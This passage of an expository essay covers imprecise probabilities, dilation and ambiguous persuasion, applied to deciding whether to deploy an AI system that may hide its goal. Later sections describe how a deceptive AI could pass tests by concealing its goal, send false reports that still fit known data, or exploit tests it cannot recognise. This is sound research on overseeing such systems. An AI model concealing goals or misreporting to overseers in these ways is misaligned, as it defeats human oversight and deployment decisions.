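If C has the parole, the guard has to name B. If A has it, the guard can name either B or C, and names B with some probability δ. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show that A's chance of living is then

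δ/(1 + δ).

Nothing in the story indicates whether the guard has a preference, though many people assume there is none, which makes δ 1/2 and leaves A's chance at 1/3. If δ could be anything from 0 to 1, A's chance lies between 0 and 1/2. By symmetry, the range would be the same if the guard had named C.

The ends of these ranges do not go together. A guard who names B whenever possible gives A a chance of 1/2 on hearing "B" but no chance at all on hearing "C". If *x* is A's chance after hearing "B" and *y* is A's chance after hearing "C", then

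*y* = (1 − 2*x*)/(2 − 3*x*),

so no guard could make both of them 1/2. The running example has the same structure. The 0.105 after a clean result comes from perfect concealers, and the 0.64 after an alarm comes from systems with *q* = 0.2. Someone who worries about both figures at once is worrying about a system that conceals its goal perfectly and badly.

A can reach a decision despite the wide range. Suppose the guard now offers to let A swap fates with C. C's chance of living is 1/(1 + δ), which is at least 1/2, and A's is at most 1/2. Swapping therefore cannot lower A's chance of living, whatever the guard's strategy, and Gong and Meng recommend it without reservation. The Monty Hall problem is another form of this choice. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to the third.

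De Cooman and Zaffalon (2003), in *Updating with incomplete observations*, are more guarded about Monty Hall. If the host always opens the same door when free to choose, switching may gain nothing. The contestant should therefore switch in return for any payment, however small, but need not pay for the chance to switch. They also show that this advice depends on the host having to open a door. If he could have left all the doors closed, he might have opened one mainly to tempt the contestant away from the prize, so the contestant has no reason to prefer either door. Similarly, someone who knows that a developer had to publish a test result can learn more from it than from the same result published by choice.

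### Rival updating rules

The generalised Bayes rule applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set. Statisticians have proposed other rules, two of which avoid dilation in both of these examples.

Under Arthur Dempster's rule, the upper probability of a claim after a result is the highest probability of the claim and the result together, divided by the highest probability of the result. The probability that a system has a hidden goal and gets a clean result is at most 0.10, and the probability of a clean result is at most 0.955, so the upper probability of a hidden goal after a clean result is 0.105. The lower probability is also 0.105. In this example, Dempster's rule gives the same answers as *maximum-likelihood updating*, in which the observer keeps only the priors that made the result most probable.

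The *geometric rule*, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977, uses the lowest probabilities instead of the highest. To get a claim's lower probability after a test result, it divides the lowest probability of the claim and the result together by the lowest probability of the result.

| Rule | P(hidden goal) after a clean result | P(hidden goal) after an alarm | Prisoner A's chance, whoever the guard names | Strategy that the user in effect assumes |
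|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 0.023 to 0.105 | 0 to 0.64 | 0 to 1/2 | Any in the set |
| Dempster's | 0.105 | 0.64 | 1/2 | The one that best fits a hidden goal, or A's parole, with the report |
| Geometric | 0.023 | 0 | 0 | The one that fits them worst |

Users of Dempster's rule become more worried about a hidden goal after either result, while users of the geometric rule become less worried. This happens because users of each rule assume one strategy after a clean result and the opposite strategy after an alarm. Berger and Berliner's method of picking a prior also raised the probability of a hidden goal after both results when applied to the contamination class.

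Gong and Meng call this *sure loss*, because a bettor can exploit it. Before the test, the observer would sell a hidden-goal ticket for 0.101. Under Dempster's rule, the observer would buy it back for 0.104 after a clean result and for more after an alarm, so they are certain to lose at least 0.003. The generalised Bayes rule never leads to sure loss, because under each prior the initial probability is an average of the updated probabilities, so those cannot all lie above it or all below it.

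The drawback of the generalised Bayes rule is that it gives the widest ranges of the three rules, and so dilates most often. Gong and Meng prove that whenever either of the other rules dilates a claim, the generalised Bayes rule does too. The same news can also widen the range under one of the other two rules and narrow it under the other. In Gong and Meng's invented election poll, 40% of respondents state both their party and their preferred candidate, 20% state only their party, 20% state only their candidate, and 20% state neither. One candidate's support then lies between 30% and 70%. Learning a respondent's party, whichever it is, changes the range to about 29% to 71% under Dempster's rule and 33% to 67% under the geometric rule.

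The rules also suit different kinds of news. Suppose a boxer is about to fight a wrestler, nobody knows who is better, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness later reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. If the witness saw both events and noticed that they matched, the generalised Bayes answer is reasonable, and the probability that the boxer won could still be anything from 0 to 1. If the witness means that the coin decided the fight, the probability is 1/2, as it is under Dempster's rule. Gong and Meng follow the statistician Glenn Shafer in concluding that interpreting a report properly requires a *protocol*, which specifies what the reporter could have said.

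A clean result is one of the test's two possible outcomes, so it is like the first kind of report, and the generalised Bayes rule is the natural choice for it. Proof that a system cannot recognise tests would be more like the second kind, because it would change the model of how the test works. The observer should use that proof to remove strategies from the set before updating on any result.

### When part of the record is missing

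An observer may also have to update on a record that somebody else has selected. De Cooman and Zaffalon's *conservative updating rule* covers cases where nothing is known about how entries went missing. The observer completes the record in every possible way, applies Bayes' rule to each completed version, and keeps the lowest and highest answers. If *e* is the part of the record that is available and *r* is a way to fill the gaps, the lower probability of a claim is

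min over *r* of P(claim | *e*, *r*).

Suppose a developer tests a system twice but reports only the first result, which is clean. Let *q* be exactly 0.6, so that the missing result is the only source of imprecision, and let the tests be independent for a given kind of system. The probability of a hidden goal is 0.042 if the second result was clean and 0.36 if it was an alarm. An observer who ignored the missing result would put the probability at 0.066 and deploy the system at *L* = 10. A cautious observer who used the conservative rule would withhold the system until they saw the second result.

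As with the missing medical test described earlier, an observer can correctly ignore a missing result if results go missing at random, but de Cooman and Zaffalon agree with Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern that they seldom do. The conservative rule needs a weaker assumption, that the absence of a result gives no evidence about the claim beyond what the result itself would have given. This assumption fits a developer who leaves out embarrassing results, but not a system that deletes its own logs, since the deletion would itself be evidence of a hidden goal. In that case, the observer should treat a missing entry as a result in its own right.

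The rule is often indecisive. De Cooman and Zaffalon apply it to an artificial diagnostic network, for a patient who smokes and has an abnormal X-ray. Ordinary updating gives lung cancer a probability of about 0.65. Under the conservative rule, both diagnoses remain possible, because the facts missing from the record could make cancer about 15 times as probable as its absence, or only one-ninth as probable. A doctor who needs a more decisive answer can collect the missing facts.

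### Paying to avoid a free test

Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for someone with a single prior, since they can always ignore it. Dilation can give free information a negative value for a maxmin reasoner.

Let *L* be 8.8, so that deployment is worthwhile if the probability of a hidden goal is below 1/9.8, or about 0.102. Before the test that probability is 0.10, and deployment is worth 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 under every prior. After a clean result the upper probability is 0.105, just over the threshold, and deployment could be worth −0.026, so the observer withholds the system. After an alarm the upper probability is 0.64, and the observer also withholds it. The observer therefore gains nothing if the test takes place. An observer who foresees this would give up as much as 0.02 in expected utility to avoid the test, even though running it does not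 itself reduce utility.

No member of the committee would pay anything to avoid it. A member who is sure that *q* is 0.6 expects 0.327 from following the test, and so values it at about 0.31. The trouble comes from taking the minimum separately after each result. Deploying whatever the test shows yields

0.855 − 0.88*q*

from the cases that end in a clean result, and

0.045 − 0.88(1 − *q*)

from those that end in an alarm. The total is 0.02 for every *q*, because better concealment only moves losses from the second group to the first. After a clean result, however, the observer judges deployment by *q* = 1, where the first part is −0.025. After an alarm they judge it by *q* = 0.2, where the second part is −0.659. As with the prisoners, no single strategy produces both of these worst cases.

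Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. The best plan before the test is to deploy whatever the result, but the observer will not want to carry it out afterwards. The conflict also arises at values of *L* other than 8.8. When *L* is between 8.55 and 9, and only then, a clean result leads the observer to withhold a system they would otherwise have deployed. But for any *L* between about 0.56 and 9, the Γ-minimax plan is to deploy even after an alarm, while an observer who updates before deciding will withhold the system after one. At *L* = 5, following the test guarantees 0.355 and always deploying guarantees 0.40. An observer who expects to follow the test would give up 0.045 to avoid it, which is the value of the sincere systems they would lose to false alarms.

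At *L* = 8.8, the plan looks better than the later decision, because it would be odd to withhold a system because of good news about it. But at *L* = 5, the later decision looks better, because the plan requires the observer to ignore an alarm that might mean a 64% chance of a hidden goal.

### Remedies and their prices

One remedy is to look ahead and allow for one's later choices. This works well in a problem that the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2010. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Someone who assigns heads a probability range from 0 to 1 and judges each bet in isolation by its minimum refuses both, although together they guarantee a gain of 5. A maxmin reasoner who looks ahead sees that they would accept B after accepting A, so they accept A and secure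 the 5. Under Walley's theory, refusing each bet is permissible but not required, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a defect. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) argues that cases like this actually support imprecise beliefs, once we appreciate how complicated our intuitions about them are. In the case of the free test, however, looking ahead makes the observer refuse the information.

The observer could instead commit to the original plan. At *L* = 8.8 this secures the 0.02, but the observer then has to deploy after an alarm against their current judgement. Ignoring any evidence that would dilate the range has much the same effect. Pedersen and Wheeler describe how the philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available. For a hidden goal, that would mean keeping 0.10 after every result, even though the alarm might have exposed a bad concealer.

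Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 to restrict the sets that a maxmin reasoner may use. A *rectangular* set contains every distribution that can be built by combining the probability of a clean result from one member, the posterior after a clean result from another, and the posterior after an alarm from a third. If the set is rectangular, the plan that was best before the test is still best after the reasoner updates every member by Bayes' rule.

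Making the set in the running example rectangular means adding distributions to it. The probability of a clean result varies from 0.875 to 0.955 across the original members. One new distribution combines 0.875 with the two highest posteriors, so its initial probability of a hidden goal is

0.875 × 0.105 + 0.125 × 0.64,

or about 0.17. Another has an initial probability of only 0.02. At *L* = 8.8 the observer now withholds the system from the start, so there is no plan to abandon and no reason to pay to avoid the test. At *L* = 5 the observer follows the test, which is an improvement on deploying after an alarm.

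The drawback is that the estimate of 0.10 has become a range from 0.02 to 0.17, although nobody has learned anything new about training. The new range also depends on which test comes next, so a team that had estimated 0.10 from good evidence would have to revise it because the testing schedule changed.

In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead kept the original set and plan, and changed the updating. After each result, the observer applies Bayes' rule only to a subset of the priors, chosen so that the plan remains optimal. At *L* = 8.8, this could mean dropping the priors with an average *q* above 0.972 after a clean result, and those with an average *q* below 0.949 after an alarm. The upper probability is then 0.102 in both cases, which equals the threshold, so the observer can carry out the plan to deploy.

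This keeps the 0.10 and removes any reason to give anything up to avoid the test, but the observer's beliefs after a result now depend on what they had planned to do. At *L* = 5 they could keep priors with an average *q* as low as 0.91 after the same alarm, although the stakes are not evidence of how well a system conceals its goal. After an alarm they also have to set aside all the bad concealers, the systems most likely to have caused it.

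Rectangularity gives more sensible behaviour in this example because the observer acts on alarms, but a team with good evidence for its prior gives up a lot by using it. A limit on concealment is a better solution if the team can justify one. If *q* is at most 0.9, following the test at *L* = 8.8 guarantees 0.063, and the observer will want to follow it after either result. Some conflict remains below *L* = 4.5, where the best plan is still to deploy after an alarm.

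### Whether dilation discredits sets of priors

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows imprecise probabilities to be a mistake. In his example, you know nothing about whether a proposition *X* is true. Someone who does know writes the true one of "*X*" and "not *X*" on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, then covers the heads and tails markings. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 1/2. The coin lands with "*X*" facing up, so you know it landed heads if and only if *X* is true. If your probability for *X* ranges from 0 to 1, your probability for heads now does too. White finds this absurd, because seeing a statement you know nothing about seems to give you no evidence about how a fair coin landed.

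White added an argument based on Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection principle*, which says roughly that your present beliefs should match what you expect to believe later. You know that your range for heads will be 0 to 1 whichever side lands up. Reflection then implies that your range should already be 0 to 1, even though you know the coin is fair.

James Joyce replied that what is written on the coin is highly relevant to how it landed. Someone who was nearly sure of *X* would take a visible "*X*" as strong evidence of heads, and someone who was nearly sure that *X* was false would take it as strong evidence of tails. The writing is irrelevant only to someone who gives *X* a probability of exactly 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler quote Joyce as saying that "there is no justification for treating the events as independent". The same reply applies to hidden goals. An observer who says that a test of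 unknown quality should leave the probability at 0.10 is assuming that *q* averages exactly 0.95, which is a very specific belief for someone who claims to know little about concealment.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument from Reflection by noting that each member of the set obeys the principle. With *q* = 0.6, for example, the posteriors of 0.066 and 0.47, weighted by the probabilities of the two results, average to 0.10. The two results also lead to different sets of probabilities, even when the ranges for heads are identical. But Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's account combined with Reflection can lead to inconsistent beliefs. If so, defenders of imprecise probabilities must find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept that the right probabilities in White's case are precise. White's version of the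 argument has less force in the running example, because the observer expects different ranges after a clean result and an alarm and so has no single future opinion to adopt in advance.

Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. For a single prior, "learning *F* does not change the probability of *E*" and "*E* and *F* are independent" mean the same thing. For a set of priors, they separate three ideas:

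- *F* is *epistemically irrelevant* to *E* if the range for *E* stays the same whether *F* turns out true or false.
- *E* and *F* are *epistemically independent* if each is irrelevant to the other.
- They are *completely stochastically independent* if every prior in the set treats them as independent.

Each idea is stronger than the one before it, and irrelevance can hold in one direction only. White infers independence from irrelevance, which is not valid for sets of probabilities. But Pedersen and Wheeler think Joyce is wrong that the theory forces the probability of heads to dilate. Someone who knows that the announcement is irrelevant to the coin can build that knowledge into the set, and the probability of heads then stays at 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation *improper* if it comes from a model that omits such knowledge, and *proper* if the model represents everything known about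 how the events are related. They do not insist that their own model of the coin is the right one. They argue that the dispute is about which model fits the case and does not count against the theory.

By this standard, the dilation in the running example is proper. Nobody knows that a test for hidden goals is irrelevant to whether a system has one, and a team that knew this would have no reason to run the test. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum offer another explanation of White's puzzle, that people have poor intuitions about learning an "if and only if" statement, even with precise probabilities. That may be true of the coin, but a clean test result also dilates the probability, and it is not an "if and only if" statement.

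White's argument is therefore weak as an objection to the beliefs themselves. The observer's 0.10 probability of a hidden goal was precise, but their opinion about the test was already imprecise. Before the test, the probability that the system had a hidden goal *and* would give a clean result ranged from 0.02 to 0.10. The result only made that imprecision matter for the question the observer cares about.

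The objection has more force against the decisions. If a theory can lead someone to pay to avoid information, explaining why the range widened is not enough to defend it, particularly if others can cause dilation on purpose. Much of this problem, however, comes from the maxmin rule and not from the set. At *L* = 8.8, an observer who follows Walley's theory has a strict preference for deployment before the test and no preference after either result. They may still carry out the original plan, so they do not need to pay to avoid the test, although the theory does not require them to carry it out.

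## Whether a deceiver can exploit a reasoner who uses sets of priors

In the running example, tests dilate the observer's probabilities because nobody knows how well systems conceal their goals. Someone who supplies the evidence could also cause this dilation deliberately. Economists have worked out how much that person could gain, using models in which one side designs the information and the other acts on it.

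### What a single-prior observer already concedes

The standard model is *Bayesian persuasion*, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A *sender* commits to a reporting rule before learning the state of the world. The rule fixes the probability of each message in each state. A *receiver* who knows the rule sees the message, updates a single prior by Bayes' rule and acts.

Suppose a developer wants its system deployed, does not know whether the system has a hidden goal, and can design the test. With a prior of 0.10 and *L* = 20, the observer would withhold the system without a test. The developer's best test passes every sincere system and 45% of systems with a hidden goal. After a pass, the posterior probability of a hidden goal is 0.045/0.945, or 1/21, which is the threshold at which the observer is indifferent between deploying and withholding. These models assume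 that an indifferent observer does what the developer wants, so the observer deploys 94.5% of systems. Although the observer understands the test perfectly and makes no mistake, it earns 0.90 − 0.045 × 20 = 0 on average, the same as if it never deployed.

### Making the reporting rule ambiguous

In *Ambiguous Persuasion*, Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018) let the sender commit to a *set* of reporting rules. A third party picks one by drawing from an urn of unknown composition, and neither the sender nor the receiver learns which. The receiver updates the prior under each reporting rule separately and then follows the maxmin rule.

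Their main example is a drug company that wants a physician to prescribe its branded drug instead of a cheaper generic. Suppose, for illustration, that the branded drug always works and costs 5 more, and that an ineffective generic does 10 less good. The physician thinks the generic is ineffective with probability 0.3. Without further information, the physician prescribes the generic, because its expected loss of 3 is less than the branded drug's extra cost of 5. The branded drug becomes at least as good once the probability reaches 0.5, and with a single reporting rule the company can raise it that far at most 60% of the time.

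With two rules, the company can get the physician to prescribe the branded drug every time. Both rules reveal the truth perfectly, but their labels are reversed, so a report of "ineffective" means ineffective under one rule and effective under the other. After either report, the probability that the generic is ineffective could be 0 or 1, depending on the rule. The worst-case loss is 10 for the generic and 5 for the branded drug, so the physician always prescribes the branded drug. The average loss is then 5, which is 2 more than if the physician had never read a report.

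The sender in this model also maximizes its worst-case expected payoff, so its own ambiguity could hurt it. Beauchêne and colleagues show that it can protect itself with *synonyms*, different messages that leave the receiver with the same set of posteriors. By spreading its reports over synonyms, the sender can make its expected payoff the same under every rule. They prove that the sender never needs more than two rules.

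The trick pushes the receiver towards whichever option is safe. The company profits because its drug is the safe one. In the running example the safe option is to withhold, so the trick would help a rival who wants the system kept off the market. At *L* = 5 and with no test, the observer deploys and expects 0.40. A rival who designs a test with a single rule can get the observer to withhold at most 60% of systems. With two perfect tests whose labels are reversed, the rival can get a maxmin observer to withhold every system, and the observer loses the full 0.40.

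A developer who wants deployment gains nothing from ambiguity here. A maxmin observer deploys after a message only if the probability of a hidden goal is at or below the threshold under every rule in the set. At *L* = 20, this means that at most 94.5% of systems are deployed under any rule, and the developer could already achieve that with one rule.

### A receiver who keeps to a plan

*Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng 2021) traces the gain to the receiver's dynamic inconsistency. Suppose the physician chooses a plan before seeing any report. Under either rule, always prescribing the branded drug gives a loss of 5, and always prescribing the generic gives a loss of 3. Following the report gives a loss of only 1.5 if the labels are correct, but 6.5 if they are reversed. The maxmin plan is therefore to prescribe the generic whatever the report, and a physician who keeps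 to it is no worse off because of the company.

Cheng proves that ambiguity never helps the sender when both sides use maxmin and the receiver sticks to the plan that was best in advance. By the minimax theorem, the receiver's best plan against a set of rules is also a best response to some single rule in that set. The sender could have induced the same plan by committing to that rule alone. A maxmin sender values a set by its worst rule, so the set cannot be worth more to it than the single rule.

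In an experiment, Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva gave subjects ambiguous information with reversed labels, as in the physician's case. According to Cheng, most subjects chose as dynamically consistent receivers would. This suggests that the trick would fail against most people, but it is weaker evidence about a safety team that has adopted the maxmin rule as a policy and applies it after each result.

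Consistency does not protect the receiver if it comes from changing the prior. *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) shows that a receiver with a rectangular set of beliefs behaves consistently and that the solution of Beauchêne and colleagues still holds. In the physician's case, making the set rectangular widens the initial probability that the generic is ineffective from 0.3 to the full range from 0 to 1. The physician then consistently prefers the branded drug from the start. Cheng objects that this replaces the receiver's original preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rule, which keeps the original set and plan, does protect the physician.

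That protection has a drawback when nobody created the ambiguity on purpose. In the running example at *L* = 5, it means deploying even after an alarm. Ignoring a report is sensible if a rival designed it to be uninterpretable but harder to defend if it comes from a real test of uncertain quality, and an observer may not know which kind of report they have.

### A sender who minds ambiguity less

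Cheng's protective result also requires the sender to be as averse to ambiguity as the receiver. If the sender is less averse, it can sometimes extract what Cheng calls an *ambiguity premium*, even from a receiver who sticks to the plan.

*Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) analyses the extreme case in which the sender is neutral towards ambiguity and the receiver follows the maxmin rule. The sender can get arbitrarily close to the highest payoff it could get from any reporting rule whose recommendations, if the receiver followed them, would leave the receiver at least as well off as with no information. In ordinary persuasion, each recommendation must also be worth following once the receiver has heard it, but that requirement does not apply here.

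The difference appears when the observer has a third option. At *L* = 20, suppose the observer can also deploy a system for restricted use, which yields 0.5 if the system is sincere and −1 if it has a hidden goal. Without a test, restricted use is the observer's best choice, with an expected payoff of 0.35. Suppose the developer values full deployment at 1 and restricted use at 0.5. The developer's best test with a single reporting rule recommends full deployment for all sincere systems and for 24% of those with a hidden goal, and the observer withholds the rest. The expected payoff is 0.924 for the developer and 0.426 for the observer.

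The developer can do better with two rules:

- The first rule also recommends full deployment for all sincere systems and 24% of those with a hidden goal, but it recommends restricted use for the rest.
- The second rule recommends restricted use for every system, and so carries no information.

If only the first rule were possible, the observer would refuse a recommendation of restricted use, because only systems with a hidden goal receive one. But a maxmin observer chooses the plan with the highest guaranteed payoff across both rules. Under the second rule, no option is worth more than restricted use, which is worth 0.35, so no plan can guarantee more than that. Following every recommendation guarantees 0.35, so the observer can do so. The developer then arranges for the first rule to apply almost always, so nearly every system that goes into restricted use has a hidden goal, and the developer's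 expected payoff approaches 0.962.

The observer keeps the 0.35 available without any test. A maxmin receiver who keeps to the plan never ends up below the no-information payoff, but the sender may leave them with no more than that. Cheng and colleagues consider this result unrealistically strong and attribute it to assuming infinite aversion to ambiguity. In their example, a bank regulator designs stress tests to influence an investor. The regulator earns 1.25 from its best single rule. With ambiguity, it can approach 1.5 against a maxmin investor, but it reaches only 1.28 against an investor with a particular moderate degree of aversion. The moderately averse investor also does better than under the single rule, so ambiguity does not always harm the receiver.

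If the receiver has only two options and keeps to its plan, ambiguity never helps the sender, however averse to ambiguity the receiver is. When following a test is at least as good as always deploying and always withholding, each of the test's recommendations must be worth following by itself, which is already the condition in ordinary persuasion. A safety team that can only deploy or withhold is therefore safer from this kind of manipulation than one that can also choose among several restrictions, though this would be a poor reason to give up the restrictions.

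These results take the prior of 0.10 as exact. *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (Cheng, 2025) allows a range of priors as well. If both sides follow the maxmin rule, ambiguous messages still do not help the sender when there are two states and two actions. Beyond that case the question is open. The receiver's worst case may be a mixture that pairs one prior with one reporting rule and a different prior with a different rule, so the receiver's plan need not be a best response to any single rule in the set. Cheng and colleagues show that a sender who is neutral towards ambiguity generally keeps the gain when there is a small amount of ambiguity about the prior.

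### An AI system as the sender

A sender who wants to persuade an observer benefits from being able to commit. The developer's test at *L* = 20 works because it fails 55% of systems with a hidden goal. If such a system could choose its own behaviour in the test, it would pass every time. An observer who expects this sets *q* at 1. If all sincere systems also pass, a clean result leaves the probability of a hidden goal at 0.10, and the observer withholds. A deceiver that cannot commit therefore does worse than the developer, provided the observer expects it to conceal its goal as well as it can.

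Partial commitment can have similar effects. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who commissions a report and influences it with some probability. Raising that probability can benefit the receiver and can make the sender's payoff drop abruptly. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Christian Kellner and Mark Le Quement in which a sender without commitment can still gain from ambiguous messages, and the receiver may gain as well.

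A deceptive system would also know its own strategy. Cheng and colleagues consider a sender who already knows which reporting rule is in force when it offers the ambiguous set, and a receiver who knows this. The sender would offer the set only if the rule in force served it at least as well as the best plain test. A receiver who realizes this never concedes more than the sender could have gained with the plain test, so the sender gains nothing from ambiguity. The models fit a developer better than they fit its AI system, because a developer can hire an outside auditor under instructions that leave some discretion, which Cheng and colleagues give as a natural source of ambiguity.

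In another respect, the models are too favorable to the receiver, because they assume it always knows the full set of reporting rules. A safety team has to guess that set, and a deceiver can gain by using a strategy outside it. In the original test at *L* = 20, for example, 95% of sincere systems pass. A Bayesian who is sure that *q* is 0.2 deploys after a clean result and expects an average payoff of 0.455. A maxmin observer who allows *q* to be anything from 0.2 to 0.4 also deploys, and believes the average payoff will be at least 0.055. If the system in fact conceals perfectly, which neither observer allowed for, both average −1.145.

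### How the observers compare

The table shows how far a sender can move each kind of observer. Every observer knows the reporting rules and can only deploy or withhold, and all but the last start from a prior of 0.10.

| Observer | Most systems deployed if the sender wants deployment (*L* = 20) | Most systems withheld if the sender wants withholding (*L* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior | 94.5% | 60% |
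| Maxmin, keeps to the advance plan | 94.5% | 60% |
| Maxmin, decides after each result | 94.5% | 100% |
| Minimax with a vacuous set | None, unless the test catches every hidden goal | 100% |

A vacuous set of priors gives an observer the best protection against a sender who wants a dangerous system deployed, because the sender has to offer a perfect test, which lets no hidden goal through. But a rival who wants a sincere system withheld doesn't need to manipulate this observer, who withholds it anyway. An observer with a single prior can be influenced in both directions, though a sender who reveals its reporting rule can never leave them worse off than they would be with no test. They lose that protection when they are wrong about the rule, as the Bayesian who was sure of *q* = 0.2 was.

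For a safety team that applies the maxmin rule after each result, the greater practical danger is that somebody will discredit a good test, rather than that a deceptive system will win deployment by being vague. A rival who could raise enough doubt about what a clean result means could block deployment of every system the team examines. The team can prevent this by deciding in advance how to respond to each result, but only if it is prepared to follow that plan when a test raises an alarm.

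## Uses of sets of priors in AI safety research

AI safety researchers have used sets of distributions to represent either an overseer's uncertainty about an AI system or uncertainty about the world in which the system acts. Only the first use is directly relevant to inferring a hidden goal. An agent that reasons cautiously about the world may be safer, but it could be pursuing any goal.

### Delegating to an AI that may be malevolent

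In the persuasion models, the sender designs the information, whereas in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) the overseer does. The overseer is a designer who decides which patients receive a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. From past data, the designer knows what share of patients in each known group, such as an age bracket, needs treatment. To do better, the designer can show an AI another attribute of each patient. The designer doesn't know how this attribute relates to need, so the AI reports the relationship, and the designer treats everyone whose reported probability of needing treatment is at least 1/2.

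The AI is either aligned, in which case it reports the truth, or malevolent, in which case it wants the designer's payoff to be as low as possible. The designer can check a report only against known facts. Let *x*₀ be a patient's known group, *x*₁ the new attribute, and *Y* = 1 if the patient needs treatment. A joint distribution *P* is *admissible* if

*P*(*x*₀, *x*₁) = μ(*x*₀, *x*₁) and *P*(*Y* = 1 | *x*₀) = *p*(*x*₀),

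where μ is the known distribution of the attributes and *p*(*x*₀) is the known share of group *x*₀ that needs treatment. The set of admissible distributions plays the role of Γ. The true distribution *P*\* lies in it, and a malevolent AI has to choose its report *P* from it to avoid detection. Let *U*(*P*, *P*\*) be the designer's average payoff from acting on *P* when the truth is *P*\*. The worst-case payoff is the lowest value of *U* over all admissible *P* and *P*\*, and the best-case payoff is the highest.

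Suppose that 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute splits all patients into groups of 40% and 60%. A designer who ignores the AI treats nobody and gets 0. In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer gets 0.4. In the worst case, the facts are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the 40% group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the 60% group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with the known data. The designer treats the whole 60% group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6. Since aligned and malevolent AIs both pass the consistency check every time, passing it is not evidence of alignment.

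The designer controls only the choice of attribute. Fudenberg and Liang work out the *efficient frontier*, the pairs of worst-case and best-case payoffs where the designer cannot improve one without lowering the other. When 40% of patients need treatment, the frontier consists of two line segments joining three points.

| Point | Share of patients that the attribute singles out | Worst case | Best case |
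|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | Just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trust | 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 |

At the hedge point, the AI cannot get the larger group treated. Even if it reports that everyone who needs treatment is in that group, the reported probability that a patient there needs treatment is just under 0.4/0.8, or 1/2. So it can cause at most 20% of patients to be treated wrongly. Moving from the hedge point to the trust point raises the best case by 0.2 but lowers the worst case by 0.4, because a false report can then get the larger group treated.

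Under Hurwicz's rule, a designer gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. The designer's best choice is the trust point if α is below 1/3, the hedge point if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the distrust point if α is above 1/2. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that α could be the probability that the AI is misaligned. A maxmin designer sets α to 1 and never consults the AI, much as the Γ-minimax observer ignored the test.

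If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of a group need treatment, there is no separate hedge point, and the designer trades gains for losses one for one. For example, if 30% need treatment, an attribute that singles out 10% of patients gives a best case of 0.1 and a worst case of −0.1. Fudenberg and Liang therefore advise revealing attributes that single out rare groups. The designer cannot make the AI use an attribute honestly, but the size of the group limits how many patients a dishonest report can affect.

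The designer may also know something about how informative an attribute could be. Again let 30% of patients need treatment. A designer with α = 0.6 would ignore the AI if the attribute could mean anything. But suppose the designer finds an attribute that singles out about 8% of patients, and knows that at least 24% of them need treatment whatever the attribute means. The worst case is then −0.044 and the best case is 0.083, so using the AI is slightly better than ignoring it. With the best choice of such limits, the AI remains worth using until α reaches 0.71.

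In an April revision of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the designer cap the treatment rate in each group directly. If the attributes could mean anything, the frontier is then a single straight line, on which each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by the same amount. In the 40/60 example, a cap of 40% would prevent the AI from getting everyone in the larger group treated. In their June revision, they find that a designer who becomes willing to accept more risk should first delegate decisions about the people whose outcomes are most uncertain.

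The 2025 results rest on strong assumptions. The designer decides only once and knows the past data exactly. The AI knows the whole truth and is either perfectly aligned with the designer or perfectly opposed to them, and the facts are as helpful or as unhelpful as they could be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that a malicious agent is the wrong reference point for misalignment, because the usual worry is an AI that pursues some other goal and causes a catastrophe as a by-product. They prefer to compare an agent's results with what would have happened without it, and with an outcome that has no connection to human preferences.

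The difference can be large. An AI that only wanted to sell as many treatments as possible would also send the false report in the 40/60 example. If the attribute had nothing to do with need, the designer would lose 0.12 instead of 0.6. The worst-case figure is still a valid limit on the damage, but a designer who relies on it may give up more help than the danger warrants.

### Tests that the AI cannot recognise

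Fudenberg and Liang's designer limits the damage without finding out whether the AI is aligned. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies how an overseer could find out by testing it. The AI chooses between a good and a bad action in each of *N* tests, and again in real use if the overseer deploys it. It cannot tell tests from real use or remember what it did before, so it has to choose the good action with the same probability γ every time. In real use, a misaligned AI gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. It gets 0 if the overseer does not deploy it.

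Suppose that the overseer deploys the AI only if it chooses the good action in every test. A misaligned AI then has an expected payoff of

γᴺ[*R* − (*R* + 1)γ],

which is highest at γ = *NR*/[(*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)]. With *R* = 4 and ten tests, it chooses the good action with probability 0.73 and passes all ten about 4% of the time. If aligned AIs always pass, ten clean results reduce a prior of 0.10 to about 0.005.

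Here γ is the concealment rate *q*. It never exceeds *R*/(*R* + 1), or 0.8 in this case, because a misaligned AI that behaved well more often than that would do better not to be deployed. This limit, which follows from the AI's own incentives, makes a long clean record informative.

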